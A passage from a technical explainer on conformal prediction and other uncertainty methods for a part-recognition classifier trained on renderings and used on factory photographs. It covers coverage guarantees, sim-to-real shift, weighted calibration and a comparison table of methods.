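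The 90% rate is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new photographs. With one particular calibration set of 99 photographs, the long-run rate will usually be between 84% and 95%. Very small calibration sets also limit how low the error target can be. A 10% target needs at least 9 photographs and a 2% target at least 49. With fewer, the threshold would have to be above the largest calibration score, so every prediction set must contain all the labels.

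### Why calibration on renderings loses the guarantee

Renderings used for steps 2 and 3 are not exchangeable with photographs. Suppose the classifier gives the correct label a probability of at least 99% on 90% of held-out renderings. The threshold is then 0.01, so a set can include a label only if its probability is at least 99%. If the classifier gives the correct label for a photograph 97%, the set is empty, and if it gives a wrong label 99.5%, the set contains only that label.

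*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) measured this effect for a network that estimates the pose of a spacecraft. With thresholds set on synthetic images, coverage of two groups of real images reached the intended rate at a 5% error target but fell well below it at larger targets. The shortfall was greater in the group whose lighting differed more from the simulation. Some of the failures were harmless empty sets, but 8% of the images in one group and 18% in the other got a non-empty set that did not contain the true pose when the error target was 10%. At a 20% target, more than 40% of the images in each group did. Setting the thresholds on translated images instead restored the intended coverage at error targets of 10% or more, though a small share of real images on which the network failed badly stayed outside every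 threshold.

Weighted conformal prediction (Tibshirani et al., 2019) is meant to restore the guarantee by weighting each calibration score by its density ratio. It assumes that the shift is a covariate shift, that the renderings cover the photographs, and that the weights are known. The threshold is the smallest score for which the renderings with that score or lower hold at least 90% of the combined weight of all the calibration renderings and the new photograph.

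This becomes a problem when photographs are easy to tell from renderings. If the new photograph's weight is more than a ninth of the combined weight of the renderings, no threshold can reach 90%, so the set has to contain every label, which makes it correct but useless. With 1,200 renderings that weigh 0.01 each, the combined weight is 12, and the set for any photograph with a weight above about 1.3 contains all four parts. A photograph that the second classifier identifies as a photograph with 99% probability has a weight of 99. If the estimated weights were too small, the sets would be narrower but unreliable.

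Another option is to calibrate with many synthetic images and a few real ones. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025) does this for ImageNet classes, using images generated by FLUX. Synthetic images alone gave coverage close to the target for one class but far below it for another. The combined method stayed within its theoretical limits even with few real images, and from about 15 real images it gave smaller prediction sets than real images alone. A follow-up, *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025), uses a similar design with 30 classes, each with 15 real and 1,000 generated images. Both papers used CLIP as the classifier, which was trained on real photographs, so they test calibration with synthetic images but not training on them.

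A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no test of conformal prediction, evidential networks, label-free accuracy estimates, ensembles or dropout on a classifier trained on renderings and used on photographs. A developer who uses any of these methods should therefore expect to be the first to test it, using labelled photographs from the station.

### What an average guarantee leaves open

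Even with photographs from the right camera, 90% coverage is an average over all images. If the four parts are equally common, the sets could contain the correct label for every photograph of three parts and for only 60% of photographs of the fourth. A separate threshold for each part avoids this, but each part then needs its own calibration photographs.

Average coverage can also hide a high error rate among single-label sets. Suppose 500 of 1,000 sets contain one label and 80 of those are wrong, while only 20 of the other 500 omit the correct label. Overall coverage is 90%, but a station that accepts all single-label sets will have an error rate of 16% on the gears it accepts. The developer can measure this rate directly on further labelled photographs, and probably should, because it determines how many wrong gears reach a truck.

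The guarantee does not cover parts outside the list of classes because, as Fan, Liu and colleagues point out, conformal prediction assumes that test images come from the same closed set of classes as the calibration images. A gear of an unlisted type might get an empty prediction set or a confident single label. The guarantee also stops holding when the factory changes its lamps or camera, because the old photographs are no longer exchangeable with the new ones.

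| Method | Real photographs needed | Main assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | None | Networks make different mistakes | All agree on a shortcut learned from the renderings |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None | Random zeros expose doubtful predictions | One set of weights repeats its own mistake |
| Evidential network | None | Unfamiliar images produce little evidence | Strong features produce evidence for the wrong part |
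| Temperature fitted on renderings | None | Overconfidence is the same on photographs | Confidence in mistakes rises |
| Render-and-compare | None for the comparison itself | Parts differ in shape and the estimated pose is good | Similar outlines, shiny surfaces, hidden parts |
| AUGCAL | Unlabelled | Altered renderings are closer to photographs | Mistakes keep high confidence |
| Importance weighting | Unlabelled | Renderings cover photographs | A few renderings carry most of the weight |
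| Accuracy from confidence (ATC) | Unlabelled | One threshold suits both kinds of image | A handful of renderings set the threshold |
| Accuracy from agreement | Unlabelled | Agreement and accuracy follow the same line | Networks agree on wrong labels |
| Weighted conformal prediction | Unlabelled | Renderings cover photographs, with known weights | Sets contain every label, or coverage falls short |
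| Temperature fitted on photographs | About 100 labelled | One correction suits all images | Scores stay in the wrong order |
| Split conformal prediction | At least 9 labelled for a 10% target, preferably 100 or more | Old and new photographs are exchangeable | Poor coverage for one part, new parts, new lighting |
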